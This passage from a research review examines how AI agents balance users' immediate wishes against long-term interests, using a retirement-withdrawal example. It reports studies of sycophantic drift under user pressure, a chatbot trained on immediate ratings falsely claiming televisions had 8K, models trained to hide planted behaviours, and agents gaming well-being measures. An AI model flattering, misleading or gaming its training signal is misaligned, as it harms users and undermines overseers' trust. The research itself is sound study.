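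Kelley and Riedl ran these scenarios as ten-round arguments between two copies of one model, Qwen3 235B. One copy played the assistant, and the other played a user instructed to resist any advice that called for effort, play down the difficulties and ask for shortcuts. After each round, they used a smaller OpenAI model to assess whether the assistant had shifted from the goal towards the preference since its first reply.

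The odds that the assistant favoured the user's immediate preference rose by about 42% with each round of argument. If the chance were 5% in the first round of a given scenario, at that rate it would reach about 55% by the tenth. When the simulated user drew heavily on personal experience, feelings and relationships, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with generic objections. Simply giving the assistant a profile of the user made no significant difference.

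The user in these conversations mostly repeated a wish, so the assistant had little reason to change its advice. However, the judge also counted it as a lapse if the assistant stopped pressing the user to do the difficult thing. A human agent who followed agency law would warn the woman about the tax and then obey her, and would fail on that criterion. The agent would do wrong only if they were assuring her by the tenth round that the tax hardly mattered. GoalPref-Bench combines changing the advice and ceasing to press the user in a single score, so it may overstate how often the assistant served the user badly.

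The result has other limitations. A single model played both parts, and no real users were involved. The assistant's instructions spelled out the commercial advantages of pleasing the customer and called for a "balanced" response that considered both the goal and the user's immediate concerns, but the judge penalised the assistant for moving towards those concerns.

The same paper tested whether nine models became more compliant when they knew more about a user, which matters for an agent that can read someone's bank statements. The effect depended on the kind of conversation. When users asked for personal advice, models with a profile of the user were more likely to question the user's framing of the problem. The judge picked the personalised reply as more accepting of that framing in only 27% of comparisons. In debates, it picked the personalised reply as more open to the user's opinion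 70% of the time. An agent might therefore use what it knew about the woman to challenge her if it treated her request as a call for advice, but to agree with her if it treated the request as an argument between friends.

### Whether the long-term answer is always the right one

GoalPref-Bench assumes that the goal should take priority. This is reasonable in its scenarios because each person wants the goal but lacks facts about how to reach it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained small models to hide various bad behaviours, to test a method for exposing them. One of these behaviours was recommending quick gratification over a better long-term outcome.

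A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse behaviour. A reply that clearly recommended the long-term option scored 0 ("fully aligned"). One that presented both sides without a recommendation scored 50, and one that cheerfully recommended the short-term option because "you deserve it" scored 100.

In one training example, a person who has been sober for 47 days attends a recovery programme at seven every morning. A client offers freelance work that would help rebuild the person's career, but wants check-ins at 7:30 for two weeks. In the "aligned" reply, the assistant advises refusing the work unless the client will move the calls to after nine. Asking for a later call is sensible, and a relapse could be far worse than losing the job. But rebuilding a career is a long-term interest too. The assistant also promises that there will be other projects, which it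 cannot know.

This hardly matters for Kane and colleagues' purpose. They designed the examples so that one option would be clearly better in the long run, and they needed only to detect whether a model had the habit they had planted. But the scoring would be hard to defend as a general standard for advice. Suppose an agent told the woman about the tax and the $58,200, acknowledged what a last trip with her father might mean, and left the choice to her. The agent would score 50, halfway to the worst possible score, even though its response is close to what the duty of impartiality still requires when both beneficiaries are the same competent adult.

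The assumption is safest when users have already said what they want in the long run and there is strong evidence that one option would put that at risk. It is much weaker when an option counts as "long-term" only because its benefits come later. A developer that always rewarded the later option would be setting λ at 100% or even higher, since even the long-run view sometimes favours spending now.

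### Financial advice that leans towards saving

On ordinary questions about money, AI assistants may already favour users' future interests. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write messages to a chatbot describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated people's adult lives, with changing pay, spells of unemployment and uncertain investment returns. At each age, they adapted one of the survey messages to a simulated person's circumstances, sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and had the simulated person follow the advice.

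Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Around 40% of the real people who wrote the messages had less than that, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where de Silva teaches. GPT-5.2 also discussed liquidity, meaning how easily people could get at their money, in 83% of its responses, although only 6% of users had mentioned it.

The advice was unusually patient by the standards of the economic model that Choukhmane and colleagues used as a benchmark. GPT-5.2 advised retirees to spend too little of their savings. It also told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough cash to avoid it. Alignment myopia would predict the opposite error. A retiree who follows such advice gives up comfort now for a later benefit that may never come, unless they want to leave an inheritance.

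De Silva suggests that the bias towards saving may reflect the model's training texts. Raters may also reward it, since nearly everyone recognises "build up an emergency fund" as good advice. Part of the problem was how people asked. When Choukhmane and colleagues wrote a more structured prompt that mentioned planning over a lifetime and acting in the user's best interest, the resulting advice spread people's spending more evenly over their lives. Their main results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

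GPT-5.2 may therefore be more patient than its users, as Benthall and Shekman thought a fiduciary might have to be, but nothing in the simulations suggests that its degree of patience is right. The people in the survey were also asking for advice, whereas the woman has given an instruction, and none of the simulated people argued back. Given the GoalPref-Bench results, an assistant might well give the woman prudent advice in its first message and abandon it by the tenth.

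### What happens to users who take personal advice

Studies of how assistants affect their users are seldom designed to examine conflicts between present and later interests. To find such a conflict, researchers would have to show that the same users gained something at first and lost something later. Many studies measure only the loss, but a harm that brings no benefit is a defect and doesn't require weighing present interests against later ones.

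In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary dispute and a reply from an AI model. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After these live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the other model, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. With the imaginary dispute,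 the differences were 62% and 28%. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

*Science* published the research in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). The higher ratings are a real present benefit. They also support the account of how RLHF can go wrong, because a developer training on them would favour the sycophantic model. The later harm is less certain, because Cheng and colleagues asked about people's intentions in the same session and did not check whether anybody's friendship suffered. The "dependence" in their title is a stated willingness to return, which they did not track over time. Some of the harm would also fall on the other person in the dispute, so this is only partly a conflict between one user's present and future interests.

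*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a British trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people, tracked participants for longer and found no lasting effect either way. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60% reported following it.

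Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a personal matter had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so discussing a personal matter brought no extra benefit within three weeks. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether personal advice is better than no conversation at all. People also reported their own behaviour, and the high figure for the hobby group suggests that some used a loose definition of following advice.

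When GPT-4o had details about the people it advised, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. This group also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than others who had received personal advice, though no higher than the hobby group.

These figures suggest that an agent's opinion about the holiday could well affect what the woman does. But users still exercise some judgment. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

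Heavier use over longer periods could have effects that a single conversation would not. Denton and colleagues review research on AI companions, which can relieve loneliness immediately but may make human relationships seem like more effort. Their evidence for the risks of social withdrawal and of distress when users lose access includes a longitudinal randomised trial of extended chatbot use by Fang and colleagues (2025). They also cite studies in which companions improved long-term well-being for people who already had moderate social networks. If companions comfort users now but isolate them later, users' present and future interests would conflict. However, the review gives no effect sizes, so it cannot show how common that outcome is or for whom the comfort outweighs the isolation.

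### Better work now, worse work later

The clearest evidence of a conflict comes from learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, participants solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group while they had the assistant. After it was removed, the results were as follows:

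| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. More of the weaker participants may therefore have stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

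How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who they were, although the groups had similar pretest scores.

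These experiments measured a gain in performance followed by a loss in the same people. But the loss came within minutes, and nobody knows whether it would have lasted until the next day. The participants also had little at stake, because they received a few dollars whatever they answered. Someone who did not want to practise fractions could sensibly let GPT-5 do the work. The conflict between present and later performance is a conflict of interests only for someone who needs the skill.

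School students usually need to be able to do the work without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took unaided. The tutor gave students the help they wanted but left them less prepared for the exam, which makes this the strongest example among these studies of a real conflict between present requests and later interests. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the tutor designed to support learning reduced the harm. They also report that Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework.

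Some evidence also comes from adults at work. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Citing Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), they also warn that people who use AI to cover a gap in their skills may feel competent without understanding the work. Liu and colleagues count Shen and Tamkin's study among those with small samples. Losing the ability to do a task unaided may matter little to a professional who will always have the assistant, but specialists who check an AI system's work need the same expertise that heavy use may weaken.

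Practising with an AI system can also build skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another trial, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most of the measures, which is a large effect, though it would serve their later interests only if it lasted. These people did the work themselves and the AI system commented on it, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' participants had the assistant do the work for them. If the assistant offers hints before answers, a student who asks for help tonight may therefore be able to finish the homework and still pass the exam. It is harder for the woman to get both things she wants, because she cannot spend the $20,000 and also keep it invested, but her agent could still look for a cheaper way to pay for the trip.

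## Developers' rules and training methods that count later interests

Whether an agent looks for a cheaper way to pay for the holiday, or mentions the tax at all, depends partly on how its developer wants it to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe the behaviour they want, and both use them in training. A developer can also change the feedback a model learns from by showing raters some of a response's consequences before they judge it.

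### OpenAI's rule: warn, then comply

The overview in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed preventing "serious harm to users or others" among the company's aims, and a slightly poorer retirement might not count as serious harm. On 29 October 2026 the company published a reorganised version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

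The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them. Faithfulness means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

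These definitions do not settle the retirement case, because both the trip and her old age may matter to the woman. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a more specific passage that comes closer to settling it. OpenAI warns there against two errors. A model that follows instructions only literally, or "optimizes for immediate approval", fails people in situations they did not anticipate. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. The model can raise these points, but it should not act as though the user had already reached the conclusion it expects.

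When a lawful request would harm only the user later, the passage supports complying with a warning, rather than complying without one or declining. The woman's agent would tell her that a $20,000 withdrawal leaves her $13,600, estimate what the money could be worth at 67, perhaps suggest using ordinary savings, and then make the withdrawal if she still wanted it. Mowshowitz similarly takes OpenAI's position to be that the model should warn people who are being foolish but let them go ahead. Even an agent that was 90% sure she would regret the trip would have to tell her so, but could not act on the prediction.

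In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it does not want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by priority. OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument concerns society's good, but it seems even stronger for a decision that mainly affects the person making it.

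### What the rule leaves to the model

OpenAI wants models to raise such considerations "when appropriate", and its example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. That case is easy because a reminder takes a few seconds to read and the sender may have calmed down within the hour. The example gives no guidance on how large a loss must be to deserve a warning, or on whether the agent should repeat a warning that the woman has already dismissed. OpenAI adds that a choice that seems harder in the moment may better serve a user's "deeper commitments", but the woman may be deeply committed both to a secure retirement and to her father. Mowshowitz similarly argues that many of the new version's examples have such obvious answers that they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

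According to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec a model should also use context and a user's history to adapt its answers without overriding the details of a request. So the agent could ask whether she is sure because of what she said about retirement last winter, but it could not withdraw only $10,000 for that reason.

OpenAI also reclassified the principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions as "user-level", which means users can explicitly override it. The tax is arguably a side effect of the withdrawal. A woman tired of her agent's caveats could tell it to stop mentioning side effects, and might then not hear about the $6,400. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference, given what users could already do.

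The reference to professional norms could make the agent more protective, depending on the profession. A bank clerk generally processes a valid withdrawal form, while a good financial adviser would first ask the user what other savings she has. An agent with access to her accounts does some of both jobs.

The Model Spec describes an aim that OpenAI's products do not always meet. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the company's acknowledgement that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and points out that people can find out how closely the models follow it only by using them.

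### Anthropic's emphasis on character

When Anthropic announced the 2026 version of its constitution, it described the document as an account of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and the reasons for them. The company uses the constitution in training and thinks that explaining the reasons makes Claude more likely to develop good values. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns that its model's outputs may fall short of what its document describes.

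Comparing the two documents, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's five values as "deontological principles and rules of action", meaning duties for the model to follow. He writes that Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

Trust law offers a rough parallel. Under *Howe*, English trustees had to sell wasting assets, whereas trustees of newer trusts must decide for themselves what is fair. Similarly, a rule to warn and then comply lets the woman predict what her agent will do. An agent that relied on good character would have to judge, as a good friend might, whether to ask about her father before mentioning the tax, and how hard to press her. It could respond better to unusual circumstances, but she would find it harder to know in advance whether it would comply, warn her or refuse, and to show afterwards that it had treated her badly.

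This difference is one of degree, because a model also needs judgment to decide when OpenAI's warnings are appropriate. Good character doesn't settle the disagreement about the holiday either, since two kind and sensible friends could give the woman opposite advice.

### Reliance that people do not endorse

The woman's later interests include having money and being able to manage without the agent. One test of whether she relies on it too much is whether she would approve of that reliance if she thought about it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people often would not. The paper studies people who treat AI models as all-knowing authorities on subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, this use increased between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users.

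They also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories. Participants were often unaware that they used AI in this way, and expressed dissatisfaction once they saw the analysis. The group was small, and telling people that they are handing their decisions to a machine may itself cause some of the dissatisfaction. Still, the finding suggests that continued use is weak evidence of approval.

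A rule about individual requests could easily miss this problem. Suppose the woman asks her agent every month whether she can afford something. Each question is reasonable, and she wants a plain yes or no, but after 27 years she might have little idea how to run her own finances. OpenAI's value of human agency would favour explaining the answer so she could work out the next one herself, while its value of faithfulness might favour the short answer she asked for.

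Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this kind of reliance partly to how people perceive AI and partly to how the models behave. Developers can change that behaviour through training.

### Judging a response after its consequences

In ordinary RLHF, raters judge a response before anyone has acted on it, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen, and the assistant can influence those expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they judge the response.

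Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which models have it. The training works as follows:

1. The customer asks the chatbot about three televisions.
2. The customer chooses one, or buys nothing.
3. A separate language model, acting as a "world model", simulates what happens next. For example, the customer finds out whether the television has 8K resolution.
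4. A rater who knows the outcome compares this interaction with another one and picks the better.
5. The developer trains the chatbot towards the interactions that raters preferred.

Steps 1, 4 and 5 resemble ordinary RLHF, except for what the rater knows. Liang and colleagues express the difference as two expected values. In simplified form:

Foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

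Hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the world model

Here s is the true state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and U(s) is how well the user's choice turns out in that state. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The television lacks 8K, but the chatbot's sales talk leaves the customer 90% sure that it has 8K. The foresight value of buying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the misleading conversation scores higher than an honest one that ends without a purchase. If the world model has the correct specification, the hindsight value of buying is −1, so the honest conversation scores higher.

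The world model will sometimes be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the method still removes the incentive to mislead, provided the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the user. For example, if the chatbot makes a customer too optimistic about a television, the television will not perform any better in the simulation.

They tested the method with simulated customers in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The chatbots were small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the world model in the main experiments. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting and used 10,000 of them for training. The chatbot scored 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed to meet the customer's requirement. If the purchase met it, the score was the price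 of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the chatbot scored 0.5 if the customer paid $1,000 for a television when a $500 one would have met the requirement.

In the shopping setting, training a chatbot on immediate ratings steadily raised customers' satisfaction while their true scores fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight training, satisfaction and true scores both rose, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

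Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for an online shopping exercise. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service immediately after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it. Returns were the measure of regret. Afterward, everyone rated the service again.

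| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The experiment therefore supports the earlier argument that ratings can miss harm a user has not yet noticed.

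Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, but the effect on sycophancy was small. On one benchmark measure, where lower is better, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and hindsight training lowered it to 0.667.

### What hindsight would change for the woman

Hindsight training should discourage an agent from leaving out the $6,400 tax bill. The rater would see the simulated bill before judging the response, so a cheerful reply that omitted it would look much worse. This would address the part of her problem that comes from missing information.

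The shopping experiment tested only part of her problem. Liang and colleagues gave each participant a fixed requirement, so everybody agreed on what a good outcome was, and participants learned the result within minutes. The woman has no such requirement, so raters who saw her at different times could honestly prefer different responses. A month after the trip, a rater might see a happy daughter with photographs of her father. Another might see a tax bill the following spring, and a third, seeing her at 67, would see a smaller pension. The last rater would also see the missing money more clearly than a holiday long past, so hindsight could replace a bias towards the present with one towards the future.

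A simulation could cover all 27 years, but someone would then have to decide how much each year counts. Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as a discounted sum:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

In this formula, r is how good period t is for the user, given the state of the world sₜ, the user's action aₜ and the user's preferences θ. The discount factor γ plays the same role as δ in the model of present bias. It must be set outside the method, and its value could again decide whether the holiday or saving scores higher.

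Errors in the simulation would matter more for her than for someone buying a television. At 3% annual growth after inflation, the $20,000 would leave her about $34,700 after tax at 67, and at 7% about $96,900. For someone who discounts at 5%, the lower figure favours the holiday and the higher one favours saving. The agent would have no incentive to exaggerate either figure, but training would still teach it the simulator's mistake, which it would repeat to every user. If the simulator were a language model with the bias towards saving that researchers found in GPT-5.2's financial advice, the agent could learn that bias too.

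The protection against manipulation also depends on when the agent stops advising the user. In Liang and colleagues' model, the user first consults the AI system and then acts alone. An agent that advised the woman for 27 years would keep influencing her choices and her opinion of them, so a simulation of her later life would have to include the agent's later messages. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions involve many stages over a long period, and suggest that simulated outcomes will need to change with the user's circumstances and interactions.

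### Training on longer-term well-being

Some developers might prefer to learn from users' actual outcomes. In their August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and ordinary preference training could remain the default for tasks such as coding or summarising.

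Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romantic partner's mixed signals. An assistant may be right each time it says the other person is probably just busy, but weeks of such replies can keep the user from facing the situation honestly. Rating each reply separately will not penalise this pattern. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that might, at increasing cost.

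The cheapest way to train a model to account for users' later interests is to score individual replies for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being. A reply might earn points for helping the user live with uncertainty, inviting them to consider someone else's perspective, or offering sympathy without endorsing their view of events. Researchers would still have to check whether these features lead to better outcomes.

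A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how it will eventually turn out. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that the woman will be content with her decision is 50% when she makes her request, 70% after the agent explains the tax, and 65% after it presses her too hard. The two replies earn +0.20 and −0.05. The total, +0.15, is the difference between the last prediction and the first, so the agent cannot earn more by prolonging the conversation. Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique, called potential-based shaping, helps to assign credit but does not determine the goal. Someone must still decide what "content" means and at what age to measure it.

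The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by their results and favour those that led to less regret or greater clarity. The developer must wait for these results but no longer has to work out which reply caused them.

For pensions, that wait would be long and the signal weak. Suppose a certain kind of warning raised the share of users who were satisfied at 67 from 60% to 62%. To detect this at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a developer would have to follow about 9,300 users with the warning and 9,300 without it for 27 years. By contrast, about 200 immediate ratings would be enough to detect a 60–40 preference between two replies.

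Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users for feedback days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and questions about the particular decision. They would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train models on them only after researchers had validated the measures. Delayed feedback could work well for advice about an apology or a difficult conversation with a manager. It could mislead a developer about the holiday, because three weeks after the trip the woman might be delighted with it and still not have filed her tax return. If developers ask too soon, pleasing advice can look even better than it would in an immediate rating.

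### When the measure becomes the target

A model can also exploit any measure of well-being used to train it. An assistant that earned points for inviting other perspectives could end every reply by asking how the other person might feel, whether or not the question helped. One trained to reduce regret could tell users that their past choices had been wise. It might also steer users away from decisions that people tend to regret, such as changing careers, although some users would have benefited from trying.

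Follow-up surveys can be biased even without any manipulation. People who found the agent irritating may stop using it and be less likely to reply, so the developer would hear mostly from those who liked it. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up answers can be sparse and biased, and that collecting them could encourage surveillance. They reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. They want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from users who agree.

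To limit gaming, Anderson and colleagues propose treating helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's agency as separate targets, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. They would also have companies disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat the same tests after every major update. With separate targets, an assistant could not make up for a false statement by making the user feel better. But the company would still have to decide how much each target counts, and Anderson and colleagues want the weights to vary with the situation and the role the user has chosen for the assistant.

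They suggest three such roles. As a concierge, the woman's agent would carry out the withdrawal. As a collaborator, it would work through the options with her. As a coach, it would challenge her and use goals she had stated to explain its objections. She could overrule it in any role or switch it to another. Some people would prefer to keep the model as it is and add these roles through the design of the app. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for immediate approval would keep working against such features.

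Letting users choose makes the coach easier to defend, but the people who need it most may not choose it. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's terms, a sophisticated person expects to be tempted and so has a reason to choose a coach in advance, while a naive person expects to keep her plans and sees no need for one. The woman could also choose the coach in January, when she is thinking about her pension, and switch to the concierge in June, when she wants to book the flights.

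## Warnings, delays and limits users set for themselves

The coach gives the woman's later interests little protection if she can switch it off as soon as she wants to spend money. Her agent could do more without refusing her. From least to most restrictive, it could state the later cost, ask a clarifying question, offer a cheaper alternative, delay the withdrawal, enforce a limit she had set earlier, or require a second confirmation or another person's agreement. It would refuse only after those measures.

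### Stating the later cost

A warning protects a user from acting without information she needs, and it takes only a few seconds to read. It fails if she ignores it, disbelieves it or has already seen it many times.

A warning can also fail because the agent is too vague. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), people talked to a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. When the chatbot was told to correct the misconception, people's agreement with it fell by about 49 points more, on a scale from −100 to 100, than it did among people who did an unrelated task. When the chatbot was told only to discuss the misconception, average agreement hardly changed, and 27.6% of people became noticeably more convinced, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. In a separate experiment, the effect of a correction was still measurable ten days later. Corrections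 worked less well when the chatbot pitched them below a person's level of financial knowledge.

The tax bill suits this approach because it has a right answer. The agent should not argue in the same tone about whether the holiday is worth $58,200 at age 67, since that question has no right answer. Ross and colleagues also measured only people's beliefs, not what they later did with their money.

Large trials of pension messages have found small effects on behaviour. *Behavioural messages amplify tax incentives* reports an Estonian trial of 127,974 people, in which researchers emailed randomly chosen participants reminders about the tax benefits of voluntary pension contributions. According to *Reminders to the rescue* (2024), a poster on the same trial, 9.90% of people contributed with a reminder and 8.96% without, or about one extra contributor for every 106 people emailed. J-PAL's *Personalizing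 Information to Improve Retirement Savings in Chile* reports that personalised figures at self-service kiosks raised voluntary contributions, but the effect faded. Both trials encouraged people to put money in. A warning given to the woman just as she is about to take money out could have a larger effect, but neither trial tested one.

### Meeting an older self

People may not care about a figure for age 67. Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about one's distant future self, and some researchers have tried to strengthen that concern by showing people what they might look like when they are older.

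Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, tested this on 48,853 Mexican savers who used a pension app. Everyone received messages encouraging them to save, but half were also invited to take a selfie and see it aged by about 20 years. In that half, 28% took a selfie. One-time contributions came from 1.7% of that half and 1.5% of the control group, a difference of 57 people. The researchers found no significant effect on either of the two participation outcomes they had registered in advance, which were signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution. The software was cheap, though, so even a small effect might be worthwhile.

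AI systems can talk to a user as the user's older self. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were undecided between two options, mostly about education, work or where to live. Participants talked for at least seven minutes with Claude, which played them 30 years older, using an aged photograph and a clone of their voice. A control group instead thought the decision over alone.

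Of the 38 people who met two older selves, one for each option, 13 changed their preference, compared with 4 of 37 in the control group. People who met only one older self were two to three times as likely as the control group to switch to that self's option, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance. In another group, the system added an older self who had taken a third path that the participant had not mentioned, and 8 of 40 people chose that path.

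Nobody checked what the participants went on to do, and people who change their minds do not necessarily choose better. The conversations also did no more than quiet thought to reduce inner conflict or strengthen people's connection with their future selves. *Future You* (2025) did find that people who talked to an older self were more hopeful and felt more connected to their future selves than those who talked to a neutral voice, but it had only 92 participants and relied on questionnaires.

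Stronger feelings may not change behaviour. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,654 American parents one of three texts: a factual report on climate change, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or an AI-written letter from their own child in 2050. Both letters increased parents' concern for future generations, but neither detectably changed donations or support for climate policy. *Bloom* (2025), a four-week trial of an AI exercise coach with 54 people, also found clearer changes in attitudes than in short-term activity.

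A simulated older self also raises a fairness problem, because the model invents everything she says. An agent that showed the woman only a contented 67-year-old who had stayed home would be like a trustee who wrote the children's letters for them. If the agent used this method at all, it should also show her a 67-year-old who had gone on the trip, and tell her that both were invented.

### Asking a question and offering something cheaper

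A clarifying question protects her from an agent that has misunderstood her request, though answering it takes a little time and means giving up some privacy. The question fails if the agent could look up the answer or words the question to steer her. Her reason for the withdrawal is worth asking about because it can change how much tax she owes. If she wanted the money for a college course, she might not owe the additional 10% tax of $2,000.

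An AI system can also ask questions to make up for what users leave out. Choukhmane and colleagues found that AI financial advice differed by users' gender, financial literacy and experience with AI, partly because these groups wrote different messages. But the model also gave different groups different advice when their messages were otherwise identical, and asking the user a question would not fix that.

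A cheaper alternative can leave her better off at both ages. Every $1,000 she cuts from the cost of the trip leaves about $1,470 in the account, which would be worth about $4,300 after tax at 67.

Some alternatives cost more than they first appear to. If she borrowed $13,600 for three years at 12%, she would pay about $2,700 in interest, well under the $6,400 in tax. But if she would otherwise have saved the repayments at 5%, they could have grown to about $56,400 by age 67, nearly as much as the $58,200 she would give up by withdrawing the money.

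An alternative also fails if it doesn't serve the purpose of the trip. A week at a nearby beach is no substitute if she wants to take her father to the town where he was born. And a developer that earned commission on loans could use the offer of an alternative to sell her a loan.

### Making her wait

A delay protects a user from passing impulses and gives her time to discover a mistake or a fraud. But she can lose anything that depends on acting quickly, such as a low fare. Suppose a three-day delay costs users $50 on average, and anyone who changes her mind is $2,000 better off, roughly the long-run loss from the withdrawal in the earlier example. The delay then breaks even if one user in 40 changes her mind. But the delay could harm some users far more than the average, such as one whose father goes into hospital on the second day.

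The timing of the decision also matters, because present bias is strongest when she can have the money immediately. If the agent tells her at the start that the money will take a week, she decides while it is still a week away. But if the agent waits a week and then asks again with the money ready, she faces the same temptation as before. If the trip is months away, a delay does nothing about present bias.

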